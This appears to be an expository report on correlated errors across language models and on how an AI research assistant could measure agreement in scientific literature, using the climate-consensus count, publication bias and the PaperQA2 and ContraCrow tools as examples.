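Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured agreement among several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used stored answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task with no answer key.

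Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their overall agreement says little about shared errors, meaning the same wrong answer given by different models. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\text{questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions on which both models were wrong}}$$

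The average match rate was 42% on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM. Models that picked their wrong answers at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Chance matches are rarer on Hugging Face because most of its questions have nine wrong options, while HELM's have three. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

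Some of the closest pairs had an obvious connection. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also handles images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Agreement between those two models therefore adds little evidence beyond what either model's answer provides alone.

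Sharing a developer raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face, raised it by about 8. These effects are small compared with the gap of nearly 30 points between the average match rate and chance. Two models of average accuracy from different developers still matched on roughly 40% of their joint errors on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Similarly, dropping closely related models from a climate ensemble removes little of the similarity in the models' errors.

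Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM than on Hugging Face. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the expected match rate rose by about 13 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. A likely reason is that weak models miss many easy questions more or less at random, so their wrong answers often differ. Strong models mostly miss questions that have a plausible wrong option, and they tend to choose the same one.

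Shared errors also matter when a developer uses a second model to check the first one's answers, because the checker will approve a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models used as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, and they would choose the same one of the three wrong options in a third of those cases. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12% of questions, a figure assumed for this example, and that they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, as on HELM.

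| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only one right | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Chance that a shared answer is wrong | 2% | 9% |

The last row is the number of questions with a shared wrong answer divided by the number with any shared answer. In the correlated case, that is 7.2/(72 + 7.2), or about 9%.

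With independent errors, the second model repeats the first model's right answers 80% of the time and its wrong ones 6.7% of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a likelihood ratio of 12. With correlated errors, it repeats right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time, and the ratio drops to 2.5. Agreement then still raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 91%, but someone who assumed independence would put that chance at 98%.

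The assumed 12% is a little high but not unreasonable. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' errors, counting each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, and found average correlations of 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder test. With those correlations, both models in the example would be wrong on 10–11% of questions, and 8–9% of their shared answers would be wrong.

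Chen also found that the developer made little difference. On the mixture of tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. On the harder test, the two figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

### Newer models still fail together

The models that Kim and colleagues studied date from 2025 or earlier, and many have long been out of use. Newer models are more accurate, so based on the study's results, a larger proportion of their remaining errors should be shared.

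A test of legal knowledge fits this expectation. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Shared errors may not fully explain the vote's lower score, because weaker models can also outvote the best one when their errors are unrelated.

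The paper argues that the models collectively "know" more than the vote shows, since at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if the questions have four options each, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Chen studied how often no model is right. He expanded his pool to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them competition maths problems, which leave little room for lucky guesses. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote or other method that picks one of their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The models may have given different wrong answers to those 17 problems, so 5.2% is an upper limit on how often they all gave the same wrong answer.

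A standard statistical model that estimates joint failures from pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 failures the comparison is imprecise, but Chen also proves that no calculation from pairs alone is reliable. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. In one case, all three models are wrong on one quarter of the questions, and a different single model is wrong on each remaining quarter. In another, all three are right on one quarter, and a different pair is wrong on each remaining quarter. The accuracies and pairwise overlaps are the same in both cases, but the whole panel fails on 25% of questions in the first and on none in the second. A developer who wants to know how often a panel of five models fails together has to test the whole panel.

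The test format also affects how often all the models are wrong. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without showing the answer options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. Users of a research assistant rarely supply four options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model in a panel will be wrong.

### Separating shared faults from tempting answers

Kim and colleagues' chance level assumes that all the wrong options are equally attractive. In practice one is often more tempting than the others, so even two unrelated models would match more than a third of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions and sampled five answers to each question from every model.

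For each pair of models, they take all the cases in which at least one was wrong and calculate the fraction in which both gave the same wrong answer. Call this fraction $W$. In the correlated example above, it is 7.2/28, or 0.26. They then estimate what $W$ would be if the two models erred independently:

$$W_{\text{chance}} = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2}\,h, \qquad \kappa = \frac{W - W_{\text{chance}}}{1 - W_{\text{chance}}}.$$

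Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates, and $h$ is how often wrong answers from the other 36 models match each other on the same questions. A tempting wrong option raises $h$ and therefore the chance level, $W_{\text{chance}}$. If $h$ is 0.5 in the example, $W_{\text{chance}}$ is about 0.06 and $\kappa$ is about 0.21. A $\kappa$ of zero would mean the pair shares no more errors than expected by chance.

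Tieman and Markou found average values of $\kappa$ between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similar the models in a pair were. So models from 2026 share more errors than tempting options alone would produce, though somewhat fewer than the pair in the example.

This correction helps with choosing between pairs of models, but it removes some of the agreement that should worry a user. If a wrong option is plausible enough that every model picks it, their agreement is as misleading as if they had copied one another. The uncorrected rate is therefore the relevant one for deciding how far to trust a shared answer.

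### Why models share mistakes

The most obvious cause of agreement is overlapping training text. Developers collect much of the same public material from the web, including popular misconceptions. If an encyclopaedia gives the wrong year for a dam and hundreds of websites copy it, models from five companies may all learn that year. Their matching answers would then come from a single source and would not independently confirm the year.

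Some developers also train models on the output of other models. For example, Tieman and Markou tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by taking one of Meta's Llama models and training it further on answers from DeepSeek's own model, R1. The resulting model could inherit errors from both Llama and R1. Developers can also train on model output unintentionally, because the web text they collect now includes a great deal written by models.

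Tuning on human preferences may also make models more alike. If people everywhere prefer a clear answer over "I don't know", the models will learn to guess in the same situations. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found that a language model's code varies less than the code it learned from, and that models tuned with human feedback vary even less. That work compared answers from one model, so it supports the idea only indirectly. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that different models represent text internally in similar ways, which could lead them to make similar mistakes.

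None of these studies can measure how much each cause contributes, because they compare finished models and most developers don't publish their training data. A proper test would train several models from scratch and vary one factor at a time, which is very expensive at the scale of current models.

A model's ancestry doesn't reliably show how independent its answers are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) groups 37 models into a family tree based on their shared wrong answers. Anthropic's models formed one cluster, and Meta's Llama models largely formed another. But one version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters differed sharply from all the other models, including its close relatives. Bradley suggests it as the best choice for a relatively independent answer. It may be, but its answers may also differ because it makes unusual errors.

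Tieman and Markou looked for a better way to find models that fail differently. They had each model write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the responses using a file-compression program. Texts that compress much further together than separately share patterns. After a correction for how often each character appears, the average $\kappa$ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models to 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing meanings did not help, since $\kappa$ was about 0.14 whether or not the models' responses had similar meanings. Two models can therefore write quite different things in ordinary use and still make the same mistakes on a test.

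The link with compression was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and meaning. They did not test whether a panel of models chosen this way gives better answers.

### When the models are right and the answer key is wrong

Bradley's 37 models answered more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. On 160 of these, every model's answer differed from the official one. All 37 models chose the same answer to one of the 160 questions, and 36 of them agreed on six others. Bradley found that six of these seven questions were faulty, because either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

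When nearly all the models agreed on an answer other than the official one, the question was thus likely to be a bad one, but seven questions is a small sample, and most of the other 153 looked different. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from about 23%, roughly what random guessing would produce, to 100%. Bradley thinks the official answer is correct for most questions.

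Faulty questions still affect the measurement of shared errors, because models that agree on the true answer are marked as making the same mistake. The effect grows as models improve. Suppose 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, and a model gives the true answer to all of those questions. They would make up 5% of its apparent errors if it scores 60%, but 25% if it scores 92%. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors that Kim and colleagues found. Their Hugging Face questions probably come from MMLU-Pro too, since the number and format match.

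When models strongly agree that a published claim is wrong, a research assistant has reason to recheck the claim. That agreement isn't enough to reject it, because the models may all have learned the same misconception.

### Disagreement as a warning

The best case for asking several models rests on their disagreements. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models could flag errors that one model makes consistently. They use three quantities:

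$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AU} &= 1 - \text{average similarity among the model's own answers}\\
\text{TU} &= 1 - \text{average similarity between its answers and other models' answers}\\
\text{EU} &= \text{TU} - \text{AU}
\end{aligned}$$

AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, EU for epistemic uncertainty and TU for their total. Software measures similarity by comparing embeddings of the answers. EU measures how much more a model's answers differ from other models' answers than from each other.

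In the dam example, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same decade and 0 if they don't. One model answers "the 1930s" every time, so its AU is 0. Of four other models, one always answers "the 1930s" and three always answer "the 1940s". The average similarity between the first model and the others is 0.25, so TU and EU are both 0.75. Comparing the models reveals a possible error that repeatedly sampling the first model could not. If all four had answered "the 1930s", every score would be 0, even if the dam opened in 1941.

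Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different developers on ten tasks, including trivia, questions about scientific papers, grade-school maths, translation and summaries. The models were Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated TU using two answers from each of the five models and AU using ten answers from one model.

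On average, TU separated right from wrong answers better than AU on every task. Its AUROC was higher by 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts, by 0.14 on questions within a conversation and by 0.13 on translation from German. TU also did better with larger models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing. Developers have since replaced both models.

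The researchers also looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where a model was most consistent with itself. Even among these, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Cross-model disagreement therefore revealed some of the errors that repeated sampling from one model cannot detect.

Judging an answer by whether other models agree works best when models give the same answer if they are right and different answers if they are wrong. Translation comes close to this because good translations of a sentence are usually similar, whereas two good summaries of an article can have little in common.

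The gain was small on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. After the researchers discarded the most uncertain fifth of the answers, 73.0% of the rest were right when they measured uncertainty with TU and 75.0% when they used AU. TU did better on the questions that combine several facts, at 69.2% compared with 66.2% for AU. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak results on some tasks to questions with several valid answers. Misconceptions shared among the models would have the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that models with similar training data can agree too much for the method to work.

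### Crowds of models as forecasters

Many questions put to a research assistant have no answer in its training text. Forecasting can test models on such questions, because nobody knows the answers when the models respond, but they become known later.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of events that people had bet on at Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money. He used 254 yes-or-no questions, but his main test covers the 94 that closed after 1 September 2025, by which time all the models' training data had ended. Earlier questions make the models look better at forecasting than they are, because their training data may include the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that closed before its training data ended and on 44% of those that closed later.

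Douven used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the plain average of the 15 models' probabilities did worse, at 0.313. That average was on the right side of 50% for only 51% of the questions.

A weighted combination did better, scoring 0.241 with weights that Douven fitted on 160 earlier questions. The models with the largest weights tended to be those whose errors differed most from the others', and accuracy hardly affected the weights. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so raising their probabilities lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that a crowd of models contains useful information that a plain average misses.

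However, a score of 0.241 is barely better than always saying 50%, and much of the gain could come from making the forecasts less extreme. A formula that uses only two of the models and can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73% scored 0.243. The forecasts did contain some real signal, though. A small neural network trained on the same 160 questions ranked events that happened above those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.498 for the plain average.

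Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, found a similar result on maths, science, commonsense and misconception questions. A majority vote of three small models scored 3.5 percentage points below the best of them. A program trained on about 3,200 questions with known answers to interpret the models' agreement scored 4.6 points above the best model. The pattern of agreement is thus informative, but a program needs correct answers from another source to learn how to interpret it.

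People still forecast much better in Douven's comparison. On 208 of the questions, the models' average scored 0.266, while the market price in August 2025 scored 0.132. The newest models' training data ended that month. Douven's prompt told the models not to search the internet, so an assistant that can read the news might narrow the gap. He also notes that Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that 12 models did about as well as 925 human forecasters on 31 questions. Those forecasters were volunteers making single guesses, whereas traders keep revising their bets as they learn more.

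*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in such forecasts. The average was 0.77 for GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model over 568 questions. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models under the effective-number formula from climate science.

Part of that correlation would exist even among perfect forecasters. If two of them correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7. So the comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from events that were equally hard to predict.

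### Questions without an answer key

A scientific question that divides experts may have no known answer for years, so researchers testing a panel of models on such questions need a substitute for the truth. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compares single models, averages of several models and groups of models that discuss a question until they reach a consensus. One task, estimating the number of small discs in a jar, has a definite answer. Another asks about research papers that editors accepted or rejected, with the editors' verdicts treated as the correct answers. Editors sometimes reject good papers, so a panel that matches their verdicts can predict editors' decisions but may not be good at judging research.

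The résumé ratings in Kim and colleagues' study have the same problem. The researchers rated 450 pairs of résumés and jobs by hand and measured how far each model's rating was from theirs. For a typical pair of models, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This is weaker evidence of shared error than it looks, because an odd human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction. If the human raters and the models all made independent errors of the same typical size, the models' differences from the human ratings would still have a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

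### Why disagreement tells more than agreement

If a question has one right answer and two models give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, although models that agree can both be wrong too. A user can conclude this from the disagreement without knowing how the developers trained the models or whether the models are independent.

In the example with correlated errors, the two models disagree on about 21% of questions. When they do, the chance that the first model is right falls from 80% to 38%. With independent errors it would fall to 46%, so correlation makes disagreement slightly stronger evidence of an error, but it also makes disagreement rarer. The models would disagree on 93% of the first model's errors if their errors were independent, but in the correlated case they disagree on only 64% and give the same wrong answer on the other 36%.

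When models disagree, it's better to consult a source outside them. The disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and the results on majority voting suggest that adding more models and siding with most of them is a poor way to find out.

When five models from five companies all agree, counting them is a poor way to judge how likely they are to be right. Unless a developer has tested the same five models together on questions with known answers, a user should treat their agreement as somewhat better evidence than one model's answer and much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

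## Reporting the disagreement found in published work

An AI research assistant can search the scientific literature and describe how far the papers agree, rather than comparing its own answers or those of other models. If a user asks whether a certain pesticide harms bees, the assistant might reply that it found 30 studies, of which 22 report harm, five report none and three are unclear. This reply describes other people's work, and the user can check it by opening the papers.

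Similarly, Staley and Rehg found that IPCC author teams mostly infer agreement from publications. IPCC's background paper for the 2026 workshops even describes confidence as depending partly on "the degree of agreement in the literature". In the guidance note, "agreement" was intended to mean agreement across the scientific community.

Counting papers also requires judgment, though it sounds more objective than assessing what a field thinks. Someone has to decide which papers to count and what each one claims, and many papers make no claim on the question.

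### How volunteers classified 11,944 abstracts

In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and eight co-authors measured how far climate papers agree that humans are causing global warming. They searched a database of academic journals for peer-reviewed papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, read the title and abstract of each paper without seeing its authors or journal.

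The volunteers placed each abstract on a seven-level scale. The scale ran from stating that humans are the main cause of recent warming to stating that humans cause less than half of it, with a middle level for abstracts that took no position. Two volunteers rated each abstract independently and chose different levels 33% of the time. After comparing their reasons, they still differed on 16%, and a third person settled those.

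| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all abstracts | Share of abstracts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Reject | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |

The well-known 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the 4,014 abstracts that took a position. It leaves out two-thirds of the papers.

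### Papers that take no position

Researchers who write about coral disease without mentioning the cause of global warming may doubt the usual explanation, but more likely they take it for granted or don't need it. Geologists rarely write that they accept plate tectonics, so a count that treated silence as doubt would find hardly any agreement about it. Silence can even increase as a question is settled, because researchers move on to others.

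Cook's team checked this by asking the papers' authors to rate their own work, based on the full text. According to the authors, more than half of the papers whose abstracts took no position endorsed human-caused warming. Across the 2,142 papers they rated, endorsements rose from 791 based on abstracts to 1,342 based on full texts, and rejections rose from 12 to 39. Endorsements made up 97.2% of the papers that took a position in the full text, close to the figure for abstracts. However, only 14% of the authors replied, and they may not be typical.

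In an earlier count, the historian Naomi Oreskes judged that 75% of 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 endorsed the consensus, because she assumed that papers on the effects of warming, or on ways to limit it, implicitly accept its cause. Cook's volunteers found endorsements in only 28% of nearly the same set of papers. Neither count found any rejections, so the gap comes from how each treated papers that didn't discuss the cause.

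### One set of abstracts, several percentages

The measured level of agreement also depends on the exact claim. *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) splits the endorsements by strength. Only 64 abstracts explicitly called humans the main cause of warming. Another 922 explicitly attributed warming to humans without saying how much, and 2,910 implied that humans contribute to it. The 78 rejections divide in the same way into 9, 15 and 54.

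| What is counted | Share that endorses |
|---|---|
| All abstracts | 32.6% |
| Abstracts with a position | 97.1% |
| Abstracts with an explicit position | 97.6% |
| Abstracts that put the human share above or below half | 88% |
| Authors of abstracts with a position | 98.4% |

The 88% shows that the 97% mostly measures support for "humans are causing global warming". Few abstracts directly address the stronger claim that humans cause most of the warming. The 88% reveals little hidden dissent, because it rests on only 73 abstracts and scientists who take human influence for granted have little reason to state its size. An assistant that reports agreement needs to specify exactly which claim the percentage covers.

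Counting authors instead of papers gives more weight to large teams. Here it changes little, since endorsing papers had 3.4 authors on average and rejecting ones 2.0. When fewer papers address a question, the choice of what to count can determine which side has the majority. Suppose one laboratory has published seven papers in favour of a claim, and three other laboratories have each published one against it. Then 70% of the papers support the claim, but only 25% of the laboratories do. The laboratory count is usually the better guide to the number of independent judgments, though it ignores that seven experiments take more work than one.

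Survey researchers face a similar choice about whom to ask. In a 2009 survey by Doran and Zimmerman, 82% of Earth scientists said that human activity contributes significantly to changes in global temperature. Among the 77 climatologists in the survey who actively published on climate, the figure was 97%. The percentages describe different groups, so they don't conflict.

### The argument over the 97%

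The economist Richard Tol disputed the count in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). He objected that the sample was unrepresentative and included many irrelevant papers, that the data were of low quality, and that too little data had been released for others to reproduce the key results. He estimated the consensus at 91%.

That lower figure depends on how Tol corrected for errors that the volunteers might have missed. He assumed that mistakes followed the same pattern at every level of the scale. Applying this to the thousands of abstracts with no position turned 293 of them into rejections, although the volunteers had found only 78 rejections in total. Cook and colleagues found that when volunteers had disagreed about such abstracts, only 1.8% of the disagreements ended in a rejection. When they used the observed pattern of changes instead,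 the consensus stayed at about 97%.

The reply is convincing on this point, and an automated count could easily repeat the mistake. When most papers take no position, even a small error rate can add more false examples of a minority view than there are real ones, or make such a view appear where none exists. If a program misread 5% of the 7,930 abstracts with no position and counted half of those as rejections, it would add nearly 200 false rejections to the 78 real ones.

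Tol's other criticisms are harder to settle. In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), he pointed out that the original paper did not test for systematic differences between the volunteers or explain how it kept their ratings independent. The volunteers also accepted the consensus, which Cook's team acknowledged as a possible source of bias. The authors' ratings of their own papers are the best check on this, since most of those authors had nothing to do with the website. Tol wrote in 2014 that he had very little reason to doubt that the consensus was correct. He was disputing the quality of the measurement, and every reasonable way of counting gives high agreement on this question. If a question had only twelve papers and no settled answer, the choice of counting method could move the rating from low to high.

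### Counting significant results

Cook's team counted statements of position. An assistant answering a narrower question often counts results instead, such as how many studies found an effect, and that count misleads in a different way when the studies are small.

Suppose planting trees along streams really does cool the water by 2°C in summer. Ten research groups each measure the effect at a few sites, with a standard error of 1.4°C. By the usual convention, a group reports a significant effect only if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 2.7°C. Estimates scattered around 2°C reach that level about 30% of the time. On average, three groups will report that trees cool streams and seven will report no significant effect.

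An assistant that counted these papers would conclude that most of the evidence is against the trees. But averaging the ten estimates reduces the standard error to

$$\frac{1.4}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.44,$$

so an average of 2°C would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. Taken together, the ten studies are strong evidence for an effect that seven of them failed to detect.

Adding more studies of the same size makes a count of significant results more likely to miss the effect, even though it makes the average more precise. The chance that a majority of studies will report a significant effect is about 5% with ten studies and about 0.1% with 50.

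The assistant could instead count how many estimates point towards cooling, whether or not they are significant. About 92% would, or about nine of the ten. So the same ten papers show "low agreement" by one count and "high agreement" by the other. Counting directions works better in this example, but it ignores the size of the effect and gives a tiny study as much weight as a large one.

### What never gets published

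These counts assumed that all ten groups published. If journals accepted only significant results, a search would find about three papers, in complete agreement that trees cool streams. Their average estimate would be about 3.6°C, nearly twice the real effect, because only groups that happened to overestimate the effect would pass the 2.7°C threshold.

Publication bias means that the result of a study affects whether it gets published. Let $s$ be the share of completed studies that support a claim. If supporting studies get published with probability $a$ and the others with probability $b$, the expected share of support among published papers is

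$$\frac{as}{as + b(1-s)}.$$

If half of all studies support the claim, and 90% of those studies are published but only 30% of the rest are, then 75% of the published papers will support it. Someone who reads all of those papers accurately will still overestimate the agreement. Theses, government reports and registers of planned studies can reveal some of the missing results, but an assistant that searches only journals won't find them.

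Repeated use of one dataset also inflates agreement. Suppose twelve papers conclude that a lake is shrinking, and nine of them analyse the same satellite record. If the satellite's sensor has drifted, all nine can be wrong together. Comparing the nine analyses can reveal errors in calculation, but not a fault in the sensor, so the assistant has four independent sources of data, not twelve. It can often detect this dependence, because papers usually name their data.

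### Systematic reviews and IPCC ratings

A systematic review is designed to prevent many of these errors. In the IPCC's background paper, reviewers begin with a precise question and a systematic search, then select studies by stated rules, extract comparable data and appraise each study's quality before assessing the evidence as a whole. If the results are numerical, the last step can be a meta-analysis, which combines the estimates much as the stream example did.

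Most climate researchers still summarise empirical studies in traditional literature reviews, which often have no explicit protocol and may miss relevant papers or accept weak ones uncritically. Climate modellers are better organised because projects such as CMIP collect their results in a common format.

In the health sciences, reviewers also use a system called GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is. They typically consider five possible weaknesses:

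- risk of bias in the individual studies
- inconsistency between their results
- indirectness, for example when the studies involved different people from those the question is about
- imprecision
- publication bias

In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx proposed that IPCC authors define a specific question, summarise the evidence in a structured form, rate its certainty by IPCC principles and leave a traceable account of how they did it. They tested and refined the scheme with IPCC authors.

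Miersch and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for the effects of past climate policies, proposing to base IPCC confidence statements on systematic reviews. They also give intermediate steps for topics without such a review, which matter because an author team can't postpone its chapter until someone writes one.

If IPCC authors adopted something like GRADE, their ratings would depend less on unrecorded judgments made in a meeting. None of GRADE's five headings covers consensus among scientists. The closest, inconsistency, concerns differences between study results. Every study of a river might find the same fall in its flow while hydrologists still disagree about the cause. GRADE therefore fits Harris's view that confidence should come from an evaluation of the evidence alone, and it gives an assistant a better way to rate evidence. The assistant would still have to find out separately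 whether specialists accept the conclusion.

### A program that looks for contradictions

A systematic review can take months. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, tried to automate part of the work with a program called PaperQA2. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe how it answers a question:

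1. A language model turns the question into keyword searches, and the program downloads the papers and splits them into passages.
2. The program ranks the passages by similarity to the question. A language model then summarises the best ones, up to 30 by default, and scores their relevance.
3. If the results look thin, the program can search again with other keywords or follow citations to and from the useful papers.
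4. A language model writes an answer from the highest-scoring summaries.

PaperQA2 was tested on 248 multiple-choice questions, each written so that the answer was in the body of one paper and ideally nowhere else. When it gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. Because it often declined to answer, it got only 66.0% of all the questions right, about the same as the people's 67.7%. The questions test the ability to find a single passage, whereas judging agreement requires finding most of the relevant papers and comparing them.

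Skarlinski and colleagues tested that skill more directly with ContraCrow, a program built on PaperQA2. It extracts the claims from a paper, then uses PaperQA2 to check whether anything in the literature contradicts each one. Each claim gets a score on an 11-point scale, and 8 or more counts as a contradiction. In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, ContraCrow found about 35 claims per paper and classified 2.34 of them, on average, as contradicted.

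Experts then examined 100 of these verdicts, along with the evidence and reasoning behind them, and upheld 70%. That leaves 1.64 contradictions per paper. The experts upheld verdicts scored 8 at the same rate as those scored 9 or 10, so a higher score didn't mean a contradiction was more likely to be real.

Seeing the program's reasoning may have influenced the experts. In a second test, Skarlinski and colleagues gave experts the same 15 passages that ContraCrow had used but not its reasoning. The experts agreed with one another on 75.5% of the claims and with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that the program was overconfident. But even experts who read the same passages disagreed on about a quarter of the claims, so there is no perfectly reliable reading of the literature to compare the program with.

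### What it means when the program finds nothing

When ContraCrow reports no contradiction, that is also only weak evidence that none exists. Skarlinski and colleagues tested it on statements known to agree or conflict with a particular paper, half of each kind. ContraCrow classified 73% of them correctly and wrongly reported a contradiction for 7% of the statements that agreed. It therefore classified 93% of the agreeing statements correctly, so to average 73% overall it must have detected only about 53% of the real contradictions.

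At these rates, a report of a contradiction from ContraCrow is much stronger evidence than a report of none. The first multiplies the odds that there is a contradiction by a likelihood ratio of 0.53/0.07, or about 7.6. The second multiplies the odds that there is none by only 0.93/0.47, or about 2.

Contradicted claims are rarer in real papers than in the test. ContraCrow judged 6.85% of the claims in the 93 papers to be contradicted. If it had wrongly flagged 7% of uncontradicted claims, as it did in the test, false alarms alone could have produced that total. The experts' verdicts suggest that its false-alarm rate was lower on real papers. But a rate that sounds low can still be too high when a program checks thousands of claims.

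Skarlinski and colleagues call 1.64 per paper a lower bound on the contradictions that experts could confirm. The true number may well be higher, given how many the program missed in the test. But the blind test suggests it could also be lower, because experts might have rejected some of the 70% they upheld if they hadn't seen ContraCrow's reasoning. It seems safer to treat 1.64 as a rough estimate than as a lower bound.

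### Conflicts that disappear on a closer look

Some real contradictions between papers don't indicate a dispute. ContraCrow flagged a 1985 paper's statement that a protein called GBP occurs only in the fluid interior of certain human cells. Later work found GBPs in other parts of the cell, but that doesn't mean anyone still defends the old statement. An assistant that counted one paper for the statement and four against would present the history of the subject as a current disagreement.

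Two other papers are more likely to really disagree. A 2010 study of bowel cancer found that patients whose tumours had more of a protein called LEF1 lived longer. A 2011 study found the opposite, and several others have supported that result. Before calling this low agreement, a reader would want to know whether the studies included patients at the same stage of the disease and used the same threshold for a high level of the protein.

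Summaries often leave out these details. Peters and Chin-Yee reported in 2025 that language models' summaries of research tend to generalise further than the original papers. Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure in men over 70, and another finds no effect in women under 40. If an assistant shortens these to "the drug works" and "the drug doesn't work", it creates a conflict between two results that could both be right. An assistant can also create false agreement by presenting three trials in different groups of patients as confirmations of one broad claim that none of them tested.

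Skarlinski and colleagues measured some errors of this kind in articles about human genes that another program, WikiCrow, wrote with PaperQA2. Experts found that the sources supported 86.1% of WikiCrow's cited statements, compared with 71.2% in the matching Wikipedia articles. About half of the unsupported statements in WikiCrow's articles had reasoning errors, such as claims that went beyond the source. Most of the others lacked the right citation but were probably true.

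### Which source wins

When papers conflict, an assistant may favour some over others for reasons the user can't see. PaperQA2 gives its language model each paper's journal and citation count along with the summary of a passage. This can help identify careless work. But papers accumulate citations as they age, so the 1985 paper on GBP might well have more than a better study from last year. Scientists also cite papers to criticise them, and according to the IPCC's background paper, a high citation count can reflect controversy as well as merit.

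Language also affects which disagreements an assistant finds. Software that matches texts by meaning works less well in languages other than English, and models learn mostly from English text produced in richer countries. If researchers in one region disagree with everyone else about a local question, perhaps because they have better data, the assistant is more likely to overlook them.

The search itself can also distort how much agreement an assistant finds. Suppose 24 papers support a claim and 16 oppose it. If the assistant misses half of them at random, the support it finds will still average about 60%. But the two camps may use different terms for the same thing. A search that uses the supporters' term might find 20 of their papers and only four of their opponents'. Support would then appear to be 83%, and reading the retrieved papers more carefully wouldn't correct the error.

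### Newer tools and the IPCC's caution

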